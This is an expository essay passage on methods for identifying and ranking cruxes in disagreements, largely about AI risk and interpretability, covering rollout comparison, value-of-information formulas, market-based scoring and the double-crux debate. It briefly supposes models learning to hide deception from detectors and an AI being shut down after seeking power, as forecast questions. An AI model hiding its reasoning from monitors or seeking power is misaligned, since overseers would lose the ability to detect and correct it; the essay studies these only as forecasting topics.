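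Still, the method can find moral disagreements. A 2026 revision of the paper adds a debate about AI and social relationships. In one pair of guests, Eugenia Kuyda, who runs an AI companion company, cites data that 80% of conversations with its chatbot make users feel better immediately. Andrew Huberman doesn't contest the data but prefers real human interaction. The models classified every conflict between the two as a matter of values.

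The percentages are less precise than the 1,118 pairs suggest, because those pairs come from only 69 conclusions. Each optimistic conclusion appears in 43 pairs, so one odd reading of an interview can affect dozens of roots. The paper's significance tests wrongly treat the pairs as independent.

For the revision, two people checked 200 reasoning chains. Neither found invented content, and neither had reservations about 196 of them. Conflicts were harder to find. In the debate about extinction, both worker models found the conflict that ended up in the final analysis 74% of the time, and they agreed on its exact location 60% of the time. The chains are therefore more trustworthy than the roots, and an assistant that used this method should probably show readers the premises on both sides so they can judge the root for themselves.

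### Comparing many answers from one model

A model's own answers also have cruxes. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, looked for them by comparing rollouts. A rollout is one complete run of a model on a prompt, including its reasoning. When a model answers the same question many times, some of its assumptions change between rollouts. The paper defines a crux as a question that the model answers differently in different rollouts and whose answer may have altered the conclusion. If the model made the same assumption about Frontier Airlines' cash in every rollout about a possible bankruptcy, cash would not be a crux of its forecast, however much it mattered to the airline.

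The researchers used two sets of yes-or-no forecasts, made in February and March 2026 before anyone knew the outcomes. One set covered 59 games in an American college basketball tournament, with nine rollouts per game. Each rollout read one of three scouting reports on each team. The other set covered 15 events from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, with about 30 rollouts per event. These rollouts did their own web searches, so they could also differ in the evidence they found.

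To find the cruxes, a model reads two rollouts and lists the factual questions to which they give different answers. It does this for every pair, so nine rollouts require 36 comparisons. Pairs with the same conclusion are included because their reasons may differ. One rollout might pick a team because it predicts few turnovers, while another might predict many turnovers but pick the same team for its rebounding.

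This process produced about 160 cruxes per basketball game, many of them repeats in different words. To group them, the researchers used a small model that scores how well two pieces of text match. Two cruxes counted as the same if resolving one would necessarily resolve the other. A clustering algorithm then started with each crux in its own group and repeatedly merged the most similar groups. Nine rollouts gave a median of 28 distinct cruxes per game, and the number was still growing. On Metaculus, the number seemed to level off at about five.

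Reber and colleagues then tested whether a model could name the cruxes without this work. They asked it to predict where the rollouts would disagree, then clustered 25 of its predictions together with 25 of the cruxes from the rollouts. They measured overlap as the share of clusters that contain cruxes from both lists.

The overlap means little by itself because it depends on the sizes of the clusters. A crux in a cluster of its own can never match anything, while a large cluster will probably contain cruxes from both lists by chance. The researchers therefore kept the clusters fixed, shuffled the labels that recorded which list each crux came from, and calculated the average overlap over many shuffles. In a cluster of *c* cruxes, drawn from *N* cruxes of which *n* are predictions, the chance that a shuffle puts both labels in the cluster is

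1 − C(*N* − *n*, *c*)/C(*N*, *c*) − C(*n*, *c*)/C(*N*, *c*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The two subtracted terms are the chances that the cluster contains no predictions and that it contains nothing else. Take three predictions and three cruxes from rollouts, grouped into three clusters of two. Each cluster has a 60% chance of being mixed after a shuffle, so the baseline is 60%. If only one of the three clusters is actually mixed, the overlap is 33%, well below the baseline.

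The predictions scored far below the baseline, which is about what a list drawn at random from the same pool as the rollouts' cruxes would score. The researchers also tried a method that takes less compute than comparing many rollouts, in which a model reads a single rollout and lists the premises that its forecast depends on.

| Forecasts | Source of the cruxes | Overlap with cruxes from many rollouts | Shuffled baseline |
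|---|---|---|---|
| 59 basketball games | Named in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| 59 basketball games | One rollout | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| 15 Metaculus events | Named in advance | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| 15 Metaculus events | One rollout | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The predictions fell below the baseline in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 events. Cruxes from one rollout did much better and reached the baseline on Metaculus. In the basketball games, though, a single rollout yielded only about 12 cruxes, which covered 29% of those in the larger pool. A reader who sees only one rollout gets some of the right cruxes but can't tell how many are missing.

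The predictions were usually sensible. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one was whether free throws would be decisive, but the rollouts differed over details such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The predictions were often less specific, but this explains only part of the gap. When the researchers asked for more specific predictions, the gap narrowed from 24.7 to 16.4 percentage points, entirely because the baseline fell, while the overlap stayed at about 17%.

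Missing information could explain more of the gap on Metaculus, where the predicting model saw only the question, while some of the Frontier rollouts cited the bankruptcy of a rival, Spirit Airlines, which they had found online. In the basketball test, the predicting model read all the scouting reports that the rollouts used, so it did not lack evidence. But each rollout read only one report per team, so two rollouts could differ because only one of their reports mentioned a fact. The 23 turnovers might be an example. If so, the method has found a difference between reports, and correcting it might not change anyone's forecast.

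Crux matching is another weak point. The researchers checked it against another model's judgements of 2,000 pairs, but that model found only 34 matches. Just three of these linked a prediction to a crux from the rollouts, too few to show how accurately the procedure recognises the matches that determine the overlap. The gap persisted with stricter and looser definitions of a match, and with three other models making the forecasts. Reber and colleagues conclude that the gap's direction is firm but its size is uncertain. They also count every crux equally, so the model may have predicted the important ones and missed only trivial ones. CruxBench, a separate benchmark, instead scores cruxes by how far resolving them moves a prediction market.

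### Asking an assistant for the cruxes

Most users will ask an assistant directly for the cruxes of a question, which is the method that did worst in the tests by Reber and colleagues. If someone asks for the cruxes of the interpretability debate and then for the probability that interpretability will succeed, the probability may not depend on the listed cruxes. The model may produce a standard list of considerations and then base its forecast on something else. Asking for the forecast first and then extracting the cruxes from its reasoning is better, and comparing several rollouts is better still. Reber and colleagues estimate that, once the rollouts exist, the 36 comparisons for a basketball game cost only six to eight cents.

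It is less clear how far the result applies to alignment questions. The basketball tests used small models. A larger one, GPT-5.4, made the Metaculus predictions, but the strongest current models might do better. Every question was also a forecast with two possible outcomes. A question about whether interpretability will be a primary defence within ten years could take that form, but one about how the field should divide its effort could not. Reber and colleagues leave open how to find cruxes for questions of the second kind.

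A bigger limitation is that rollouts show what one model is unsure about, but a user asking about the interpretability debate usually wants to know where researchers disagree. If every rollout assumed that the main danger is models learning to hide their thoughts, comparing them would never produce Nanda's view that interpretability has deep problems even if models don't learn to do this. More rollouts might not help, just as polling more researchers who rely on the same sources adds little. Rollouts can also differ at random over details that no researcher cares about.

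An assistant could avoid this by comparing texts from people who disagree, such as Amodei's essay and Nanda's reply, instead of two of its own rollouts. But it would need different instructions from those of Reber and colleagues, who tell their model to list only objective questions about the world. That excludes disputes over values and definitions, and definitions accounted for 17% of the root disagreements about extinction in the podcast study. A search limited to facts would also miss the difference between Amodei's and Nanda's standards of reliability.

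## Measuring how far an answer to a crux would move a belief

A search through arguments or rollouts can produce dozens of candidate cruxes, but an assistant has room for only a few. In one prompt, Reber and colleagues told the model to focus on the questions that would shift the forecast most, but they did not measure whether it did. Ranking cruxes requires a measure of how much someone would learn about the ultimate question from the answer to each. The usual measure is the value of information (VOI), which is how much the person expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty.

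### Value of information

The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy. For someone who gives "yes" a probability of *x*, it is

H(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*)

The term −log₂ *x* measures how surprising a "yes" would be, and −log₂(1 − *x*) does the same for a "no". Entropy is the average surprise, weighted by how likely each answer is. It peaks at 1 bit when *x* is 50%, is 0.88 bits when *x* is 30%, and falls to 0 when the person is certain.

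Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, give the value of information of a crux as

VOI = H(*p*) − *q*H(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*)H(*p*₀)

Here *p* is the person's current probability for the ultimate question, and *q* is their probability that the answer to the crux is yes. They would change *p* to *p*₁ after a yes and to *p*₀ after a no. The formula is their current uncertainty minus the uncertainty they expect to have after learning the answer.

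Suppose a researcher gives interpretability a 30% chance of becoming a primary defence against deceptive models. Her crux is claim P, that deception detectors built on one model will keep working on its successors. She thinks P is 40% likely, and would move to 54% if it were true and to 14% if it were false. Then

VOI = 0.881 − 0.4 × 0.995 − 0.6 × 0.584 ≈ 0.13 bits

A certain answer to the ultimate question would remove all 0.88 bits of her uncertainty, and learning whether P is true would remove 15% of that on average. If P turned out to be true, she would be less certain than before, because 54% is closer to 50% than 30% is. This can happen because VOI is the average reduction over both answers, and a single answer can increase her uncertainty.

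The four probabilities must satisfy *p* = *qp*₁ + (1 − *q*)*p*₀, because someone who expects the answer to raise her probability on average should already have raised it. A crux map that gives *p*, *p*₁ and *p*₀ therefore also implies *q*, so we can rank the cruxes in the made-up answer about interpretability. Its reader started at 20% and would move to 45% or 5% on learning whether P is true. She would move to 35% or 10% on learning whether Q is true, where Q is the claim that models will not learn to hide deception from the detectors. The implied values of *q* are 37.5% for P and 40% for Q. The VOI is 0.17 bits for P and 0.07 bits for Q, so an assistant with room for one crux should choose P.

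The scores for separate cruxes can't simply be added together. If P and Q are independent, each is 50% likely, and interpretability succeeds only if both hold, then learning whether either one holds gives 0.31 bits of information about whether interpretability succeeds. Learning about both gives 0.81 bits, more than the sum of the two separate scores. When two cruxes measure nearly the same thing, the combined information is less than the sum, because the second answer adds little to the first. The five highest-scoring cruxes may therefore not be the most informative set of five.

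### Closing the gap between two people

A crux can be very informative to both sides of a disagreement but still leave them as far apart as before. Suppose Erin gives interpretability a 50% chance and Felix gives it 20%. The table shows two possible reasons.

| What they disagree about | Now | If P is true | If P is false | Expected gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely P is | 50% and 20% | 60% and 60% | 10% and 10% | 0 points |
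| What P would imply | 50% and 20% | 90% and 30% | 10% and 10% | 30 points |

In the top row, Erin thinks P is 80% likely and Felix thinks it is 20% likely, but they agree about what would follow from it. P is a double crux for them, and an experiment that settled it would end their disagreement. In the bottom row, both think P is 50% likely. If P were true, Erin would be nearly convinced, while Felix would move only to 30%, perhaps because he thinks interpretability has deeper problems. The experiment would either close their current 30-point gap or double it to 60 points, so the average gap afterward would still be 30 points.

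VOI alone would not show this. P's VOI for Erin is 0.53 bits in the bottom row, about four times its VOI in the top row, where P would resolve everything.

The Forecasting Research Institute has a separate measure for disagreements, from a project that asked sceptics and worried experts to look together for their cruxes on AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) defines the value of discrimination (VOD) of a crux as how much two people disagree now, minus how much they can expect to disagree once they know the answer.

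They measure disagreement with the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If Felix is right, Erin would improve her expected score by adopting his probability, and if Erin is right, Felix would improve his by adopting hers. The disagreement is the sum of these two gains. For probabilities *a* and *b* it works out as

D(*a*, *b*) = (*a* − *b*) × [log₂(*a*/(1 − *a*)) − log₂(*b*/(1 − *b*))]

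The value of discrimination is then

VOD = D(*a*, *b*) − *r*D(*a*₁, *b*₁) − (1 − *r*)D(*a*₀, *b*₀)

The subscripts mean the same as before, and *r* is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux. Rosenberg and colleagues find it by converting the probabilities to odds and taking the geometric mean. Erin's 80% is odds of 4 to 1 and Felix's 20% is 1 to 4, so the compromise is even odds, or 50%. They call a crux convergent if its VOD is positive and divergent if its VOD is negative.

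Erin and Felix start with a disagreement of 0.60 bits. If they differ only about how likely P is, the VOD is also 0.60, because the answer removes the whole disagreement. If they differ about what P would imply, the VOD is −0.72, so P counts as divergent even though the expected gap in percentage points does not change. This happens because D multiplies the gap in points by the gap in log odds. Erin's odds are four times Felix's when she is at 50% and he is at 20%, but 21 times his when they are at 90% and 30%. An assistant that tells users a crux would bring two camps together, or move them further apart, should specify which kind of gap it means.

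The compromise probability can also produce an estimate that neither person believes. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice is 99% sure that AGI will arrive and Bob is 99% sure that it won't. If it arrives, they will agree about the risk of catastrophe, and if it doesn't, they will disagree slightly more than they do now. With *r* at 50%, the expected reduction in their disagreement is about 40%. But Alice is almost certain that the crux will remove all of their disagreement, and Bob is almost certain that it will remove none.

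### Asking forecasters for the numbers

These formulas need probabilities as inputs. For *Conditional Trees*, another study from the institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) got them by asking people for estimates. The study's ultimate question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

The researchers first interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the probability of extinction and then named events, at least 10% likely by a certain date, that would raise the estimate a lot. They picked the best event, said what their new estimate would be if it happened, and repeated the exercise for later dates. This produced a conditional tree, a chain of events that each change the probability of the final one. The researchers offered $1,000 to interviewees whose ideas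 led to the most valuable questions.

Few of these ideas were precise enough to forecast. One interviewee imagined AI locking many people out of control over some part of their lives. The question writers turned this into a list of events, any of which would count if it happened by 2030. One was that AI systems in some country stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Rewriting a vague claim with a stated test, threshold and date is called operationalisation, and the team did it for most of the 75 questions from the interviews.

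Eight forecasters with strong track records then spent about a minute judging each question, and longer on a selection of them. In the end the study could compare 13 of its own questions with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold.

These forecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25% on average. The entropy at that probability is about 0.025 bits, so even a perfect crux would have a tiny VOI. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divided each person's VOI by H(*p*), the most that person could learn, and called the result the percentage of maximum VOI. The 15% in the interpretability example is the same measure. The table gives the five best questions from the interviews and the two best from the platforms.

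| Question | Source | Mean percentage of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts think the response has not noticeably reduced the risk | Interviews | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years before 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
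| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power | Interviews | 1.59% |
| By 2030, experts think that pathogens able to cause extinction are feasible and will be cheap to make | Interviews | 1.37% |
| By mid-2027, OpenAI announces that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | Platforms | 0.28% |
| Before 2030, an AI passes the Turing test set for a well-known bet | Platforms | 0.27% |

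Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = .025). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but with so few questions and forecasters this could be chance (p = .10). The platform questions were also a fairly weak comparison, since people often choose to forecast a question because it interests them, rather than because it is informative about extinction.

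Even the best question would leave the average forecaster with about 94% of their uncertainty, and some of the averages depend heavily on one person. For the question about AI shutting people out of ordinary life, the mean score was 3.55%, but one forecaster scored 25% and the other seven averaged roughly 0.5%. That forecaster gave extinction a 0.1% chance and the event a 0.5% chance, but would raise the estimate for extinction to 10% if the event happened. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, so this scenario accounted for half of the extinction risk this person saw. The score is reasonable for someone with those beliefs, but it makes the mean unrepresentative of the other forecasters.

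The study also surveyed 11 experts who were worried about AI, each of whom answered a few of the questions. Their average estimate for extinction was 17%, and they found different questions informative than the forecasters did. The question with the highest VOI score among the experts, at 14.71%, was whether there would still be no aligned AGI by 2070. It scored 0.37% among the forecasters. A "yes" multiplied the experts' estimates by 1.5 on average and the forecasters' by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the forecasters took "no aligned AGI" to mean that there would probably be no AGI at all. A VOI score, like an opinion share, should therefore be reported with the group it describes.

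A VOI score also needs a direction, because VOI measures only the size of an update. On average, the experts thought that AI shutting people out of ordinary life would nearly double the risk of extinction. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study was surprised, since such a warning could also frighten governments and companies into acting. If half of a group thinks a warning raises the risk and half thinks it lowers it, the crux can still get a high average score, and an assistant that reported only the score would hide the disagreement.

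Among the experts, questions for 2050 or 2070 averaged 5.9% of maximum VOI, while those for 2030 averaged 0.63%. This is discouraging for anyone choosing a research project now, because the events these experts would learn the most from are mostly decades away.

Eight forecasters and 11 experts are too few to rank individual questions. Once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no question scored significantly higher than any other. The forecasters also struggled with conditional probabilities. Some first gave answers that implied extinction was less likely than extinction together with the crux event, which is impossible. Their beliefs were also unstable. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, two forecasters raised their estimates of extinction risk about fourfold, which helped lift the group's average from 0.25% to 0.94%.

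To save the experts' time, the study had five people who knew their views well guess which questions the experts would find informative. For 2030, the guesses tended to be the reverse of the experts' own judgments. A question drawn at random from the bottom half of the guessers' rankings came second with the experts, so some of the best questions for them may be among the dozens they never saw. An AI assistant that picks cruxes for alignment researchers is making the same kind of guess and could be wrong in the same way.

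Nobody can yet check whether the forecasters would change their minds as they predicted. The institute could survey them again when the 2030 questions resolve. Meanwhile, anyone can make the same kind of conditional forecast in Metaculus' public question series *Conditional Trees* (2024), which stays open until 2100.

### Reading beliefs from market prices

Dai and colleagues' benchmark uses prices from Polymarket, where people bet on future events, instead of asking anyone for conditional probabilities. If a contract pays a dollar when an event happens, a price of 30 cents suggests that traders give the event about a 30% chance. When news settles a crux and the price moves, the benchmark uses the size of the move as a proxy for the change in belief.

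The researchers started with 108,101 markets and kept 293. They dropped sports, cryptocurrency and weather, along with markets that had little trading or a nearly certain outcome. For each remaining question, eight language models read up to ten news articles and wrote one yes-or-no crux that should have an answer within a window of about 30 days. Another model later looked up the answer and when it became known. The researchers then compared the average price in the 24 hours before that time with the average in the 24 hours after.

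A market shows *p* and either *p*₁ or *p*₀, but never both, and it doesn't show *q* at all. That makes it impossible to calculate the VOI of a single crux. Dai and colleagues instead score each price move with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the price goes from *p* to *s*, the score is

KL = *s* log₂(*s*/*p*) + (1 − *s*) log₂((1 − *s*)/(1 − *p*))

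In the example of the researcher at 30%, the score would be 0.18 bits if P were true and 0.10 bits if it were false. Weighted by her 40% and 60%, these average 0.13 bits, which equals the VOI. The two always match as long as the probabilities are consistent with each other. So although one crux's score reflects only the answer that occurred, the average over many cruxes is a fair estimate of how informative a model's questions are. Unlike a fall in entropy, the KL score is never negative. If a scandal cuts a candidate's chance of winning from 90% to 50%, traders become less certain, but the scandal was clearly informative, and it scores 0.74 bits.

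Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the best cruxes, which averaged 0.016 bits, equivalent to a move from 30% to 37%. An hour picked at random from the window averaged 0.007 bits, equivalent to a move from 30% to between 34% and 35%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also did significantly better than random timing, but the other five models did not. The biggest price move in each window, chosen with hindsight, averaged 0.129 bits, or roughly a move from 30% to 50%. No model could be expected to reach that, because the biggest move often follows something nobody predicted. Still, 64% of the models' cruxes resolved as "no" simply because the event had not happened by the deadline, which gave traders little to react to.

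The scores seem to measure something useful. Three other models forecast the ultimate questions twice, once with only the news articles and once with a crux and its answer as well. Adding the cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6 and their answers improved the average Brier score from 0.198 to 0.176 (lower is better). Cruxes from all eight models improved the score, and those from models with higher VOI tended to help more. GPT-5.4's cruxes helped only modestly despite their high VOI. The researchers think this is because many of its high-scoring cruxes asked about announcements, which move prices but are weaker evidence about the outcome than actions. The forecasters saw answers that nobody could have known at the time, so the test measures how much a crux helps once its answer is known.

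The models often wrote cruxes that expressed similar ideas but used different tests. When two cruxes for the same question were close in meaning and both included a numerical threshold, the thresholds differed 84% of the time. Among all close pairs, the two cruxes received different answers 24% of the time. A crux may therefore address the right issue and still be a poor one.

The clearest example followed the theft of crown jewels from the Louvre in October 2025. The market was on whether any of the jewels would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. When police arrested two suspects on October 25, the price rose from about 24% to 43%, and Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. By the time charges came four days later, traders had already taken most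 of the news into account, and DeepSeek's crux scored 0.002 bits.

Dai and colleagues correctly conclude that a good crux needs the right test as well as the right event, but the scores exaggerate the difference for most readers. Someone who had missed the arrests would have learned nearly as much from the charges. The benchmark rewards a crux for capturing a piece of news first, which is useful to a trader. A person reading a crux map about alignment wants to know what would change their mind and may not care whether it is the earliest sign.

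Scoring questions by price moves can also overrate a question. Another market was on whether the K-pop group NewJeans, then in a dispute with its label, would perform again in 2025. The price jumped when the group announced its return. GPT-5.4's question was whether the group or its label would announce talks about restarting activities, and it scored 0.502 bits. Llama 3.3's question was only whether the members would say anything publicly about their plans, and it got the same score. A statement that they were never coming back would have counted as a "yes" to that question, so a "yes" alone is weak evidence about whether they would perform. The method assumes that the answer to the crux moved the price, but other information that arrived with the answer may have moved it instead.

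### Questions without a market or a date

To score a crux this way, researchers need a market on the ultimate question and a crux that gets a public answer on a known date, but many alignment questions have neither.

A prediction market on extinction by 2100 would not work, even though the question has a fixed date, because nobody could collect on a bet that it happens. Forecasters can instead state their conditional probabilities, as they did for McCaslin and colleagues, but the accuracy of those numbers depends entirely on how well they predict how they would change their minds.

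Whether interpretability will be reliable enough to serve as a primary defence is a harder question, because people would first have to agree on a test. An expert in the McCaslin and colleagues study suggested watching for "major progress in interpretability" by 2027. The question writers proposed three tests and required any two to be met. The first was that tools could meaningfully interpret the largest publicly deployed language models, by a standard that a panel of interpretability experts would set or judge. The second was that a paper claiming to interpret a leading model had won a top prize at a major conference. The third was that researchers had shown they could edit such a model's internals and predictably change its behaviour, which might also need a panel to confirm. A separate question could be resolved by whether Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of the field,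 thought progress had been well above expectations.

Cruxes like these use expert opinion as the evidence. If, in a crux map, the case for interpretability depends on whether a panel will be satisfied in 2027, the reader is still relying on an opinion share, but about the crux instead of the conclusion. This may be an improvement, since the panel would be judging something narrower, but its opinion would still have all the weaknesses of small samples and shared sources.

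Other alignment questions have an answer but no event that would reveal it. One is whether honesty on current tests is a good proxy for alignment in much more capable models. A researcher can give probabilities for that and for the claims it depends on, then use the formula to calculate a VOI, but it may never be possible to check the result.

A question about what to do, such as how the field should divide its effort between interpretability and other defences, has no probability of "yes" to put into the formula. The value of an answer depends instead on how much it would improve the decision, which can differ greatly from the number of bits. Suppose the researcher at 30%, who would move to 54% or 14% on learning about claim P, controls a budget. If she would fund interpretability at any probability above 10%, she will fund it whatever the answer is, and the 0.13 bits do not improve that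 decision. If her threshold is 25%, an answer that moved her to 14% would stop her from funding it.

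## Whether a disagreement rests on a few cruxes

We can rank cruxes by value of information, but even the top one may have little. If someone's belief rests on a dozen considerations of similar weight, learning the truth about one of them hardly changes the belief, and a crux map with two entries would misdescribe the disagreement. In 2017 the physician Gregory Lewis argued that most serious disagreements are like this. Duncan Sabien and Eli Tyre, who taught double crux at CFAR, replied from their teaching experience. Neither side had measurements, but a later study of forecasters who disagreed about AI risk provides some.

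### Lewis's case against double crux

Lewis accepts that cruxes exist, but he thinks they are the exception on hard questions where reasonable people differ. He thinks double cruxes are much rarer still, because both people must share the same crux. His own doubts about God, for example, draw on many arguments. If someone persuaded him that the existence of evil was no evidence against God, he would probably stay doubtful, and a believer persuaded that it was evidence might keep their faith on other grounds. People also rely on intuitions and private experiences that they would struggle to list.

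One side may have a crux that the other doesn't share. Lewis bet money against Carl Shulman over whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment nonprofit, was doing good research. He expected that losing would change his mind about MIRI. But he thought Shulman could lose and still have a good opinion of it, so the outcome was a crux only for Lewis.

In many disputes, both sides also agree on which side a consideration supports but disagree about how strong it is. CFAR's version of the technique allows for this by counting differences in confidence as disagreements. Lewis replies that if any change in confidence counts as changing one's mind, every consideration a person accepts is a crux. This is a fair objection to a crux map that includes partial changes of mind, and such a map is useful only if it gives the size of each change and leaves out the small ones.

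Lewis prefers a method he had seen good philosophers use. Each person offers the considerations that push them furthest towards their view. Together they rank these by how much their beliefs depend on each one, taking into account how much they disagree about it and how firmly they hold their positions. They discuss the considerations in order, moving on when the next one seems more productive to discuss.

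People don't need to find a shared crux this way. For example, an atheist can attack the believer's explanation of evil while the believer attacks the atheist's account of morality. The ranking also leaves out some real double cruxes. A utilitarian and someone who thinks certain acts are wrong regardless of consequences may disagree about euthanasia because of their moral theories, but neither is likely to give up a whole theory in one conversation, so they talk about something else. VOI is also low for such cruxes, since a crux has little value to a person who is almost certain of the answer.

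### Dense and sparse webs of belief

A numerical example shows what Lewis has in mind. The log-odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). They are convenient because independent pieces of evidence simply add up. Suppose Grace has ten independent considerations about whether interpretability will succeed, each worth 0.4 in log-odds, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.5. Seven are in favour and three are against. The total is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, so her credence is

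1/(1 + e^(−1.6)) ≈ 0.83

If she learned that one of the seven pointed the other way, the total would fall to 0.8 and her credence to 69%. She would still expect success, so none of the ten is a crux in the strict sense. Two reversals would lower her credence to 50%, and three would lower it to 31%.

Hugo also has ten considerations and a credence of 83%, but one of his is worth 1.8 in favour. The other nine are worth 0.2 each, four in favour and five against.

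| How the weight is spread | Credence now | After reversing the heaviest consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Grace: ten considerations of equal weight | 83% | 69% |
| Hugo: one heavy consideration and nine light ones | 83% | 12% |

A survey would record the same answer for both. Hugo's view fits in a crux map with one entry, but a one-entry map of Grace's view would mislead readers into thinking a single experiment could overturn it. In Lewis's terms, Grace has a dense web of belief and Hugo a sparse one. Lewis thinks double crux assumes sparse webs, and that dense ones are normal on difficult subjects. Many independent lines of evidence support the theory of evolution, for example.

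Progress is still possible when a disagreement rests on a dense web. Suppose Ivan disagrees with Grace about four of her seven favourable considerations and counts those four against interpretability. His credence is 17%, 66 points below hers. If research settled one of the four, whoever was wrong about it would move 14 points towards the other, and settling all four would close the gap. An assistant could list the four with their weights and say that none of them decides the matter on its own. That answer would be closer to Lewis's ranked list than to a double crux.

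### Many reasons with one hidden assumption

Tyre had worked on double crux more than anyone else at CFAR in the year before the exchange, and he agreed with much of what Lewis wrote. He found the technique hard to use and was not convinced it was the right framework for resolving disagreements. But he thought people could trace disputes to a single consideration more often than they expected, especially when two people with similar goals disagreed about what to do.

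Tyre's main argument is that a web of reasons can look dense when the reasons all depend on one assumption. He has many reasons to believe that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks, school experiments and his general trust in science. If he discovered that he was on the moon, all of these reasons would become irrelevant, although none would be false. Two people can argue about the evidence for a long time when one assumes they are on Earth and the other assumes they are on the moon.

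Suppose Grace's seven favourable considerations all depend on one assumption that she has never stated. If that assumption is false, only the three considerations against remain, and her log-odds fall to −1.2 and her credence to 23%. The assumption is a crux, but nobody would find it by testing the considerations one at a time.

Part of the case for interpretability may depend on whether its methods carry over to very different future models. The concepts that Anthropic found in a medium-sized model and the exercise with the planted flaw are separate pieces of evidence, but both come from existing models. Both would lose much of their force if the methods did not carry over.

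Such assumptions are hard to notice because people take them for granted. Tyre suggests watching for someone who readily accepts the other side's best arguments without changing their mind. In one of his examples, based on a real conversation, a person agreed with all the evidence about the damage from climate change but didn't think cutting emissions was important. They expected things to get so bad that only geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) would help, so more evidence of damage could not have persuaded them.

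### Cruxes with several parts

Another reply to Lewis is that a crux can combine several claims. Tyre calls this a conjunctive crux in his later post *A taxonomy of Cruxes*. One man told him that he would sign up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, if it cost about $50 a month and if he wanted to be identified with the people involved. Neither change alone would have been enough. Tyre considers two-part cruxes common, three-part ones less so, and ten-part ones implausible, since few people can keep ten conditions in mind. He treats a long list as a sign that the person has missed an assumption the items share.

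This works for small combinations but not for a web like Grace's. Reversing any three of her seven favourable considerations would take her below 50%, so she has 35 different three-part cruxes. In Sabien's own example, a person has eight partial cruxes and any five would be enough, which gives 56 combinations. No readable answer could list them all, so it would have to describe the pattern, for instance "any three of these seven findings would change her mind".

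*A taxonomy of Cruxes* also points out that some cruxes can settle a question in only one direction. A business owner would reject a project that was certain to bankrupt the company, but wouldn't approve one just because it was affordable. The cruxes in the made-up map of the interpretability debate are partly of this kind, because success requires both. A reader who starts at 20% falls to 5% if she learns that detectors will not work on successor models, which nearly settles the question for her, but rises only to 45% if she learns that they will.

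### The evidence from workshops

Sabien defended double crux from experience. CFAR had taught the technique to several hundred people at its workshops, and to well over a thousand counting short introductory classes. It had dropped other classes that did not seem to help, but kept this one. He reported that participants found double cruxes about ten times as often as they would have guessed. He thought most critics had tried to learn the technique from written descriptions, which he admitted were not good enough to teach it.

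Lewis did not find this persuasive. The participants had chosen to attend, some had paid thousands of dollars, and they might have benefited from each other's company or from other parts of the workshop. He compared their reports to testimonials from satisfied customers of alternative medicine. He also recalled that in an earlier evaluation of CFAR, participants rated their own improvement very highly but did less well on objective measures. Sabien had already accepted that social pressure might have influenced the reports, and said he would greatly reduce his support if most of those who reported benefits later found that the benefits had not lasted.

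Lewis's own evidence was no more systematic. He relied on introspection, on the way philosophers and scientists argue, and on one published account of a double crux conversation, in which he struggled to find a double crux. Tyre recalled disagreements that the technique had completely resolved, but mostly between CFAR staff, who knew it very well. His examples tended to be narrower than Lewis's. In one, two people disagreed about open borders because one thought that removing immigration limits would hardly change how many people came to the United States. They settled the question with published statistics and a rough estimate.

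Both sides could therefore be right about the cases they had in mind. A disagreement between colleagues over a practical decision may often depend on one checkable fact, while a disagreement about the existence of God does not. Among alignment questions, whether to train a model against a particular detector is closer to the practical decision, and whether advanced AI will be catastrophic is closer to the question of God's existence.

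One reader of the exchange warned that people who learn to look for cruxes may start to treat a dense web of reasons as a chain, and abandon the conclusion when one link breaks. The same danger applies to crux maps. Grace would make this mistake if she read a one-entry map of the debate and dropped from 83% to 20% after one bad result.

### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute's study of sceptics and worried experts, which introduced the value of discrimination, is the best available test of these claims on an AI question. The institute ran it in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together, usually with a neutral moderator, to identify evidence that would change their minds. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published an article on the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

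The study had 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, who were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well. Its ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The institute deliberately chose people whose views on the risk were far apart. The sceptics had earlier put the risk of extinction below 1%, and the organisers expected the concerned participants to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%.

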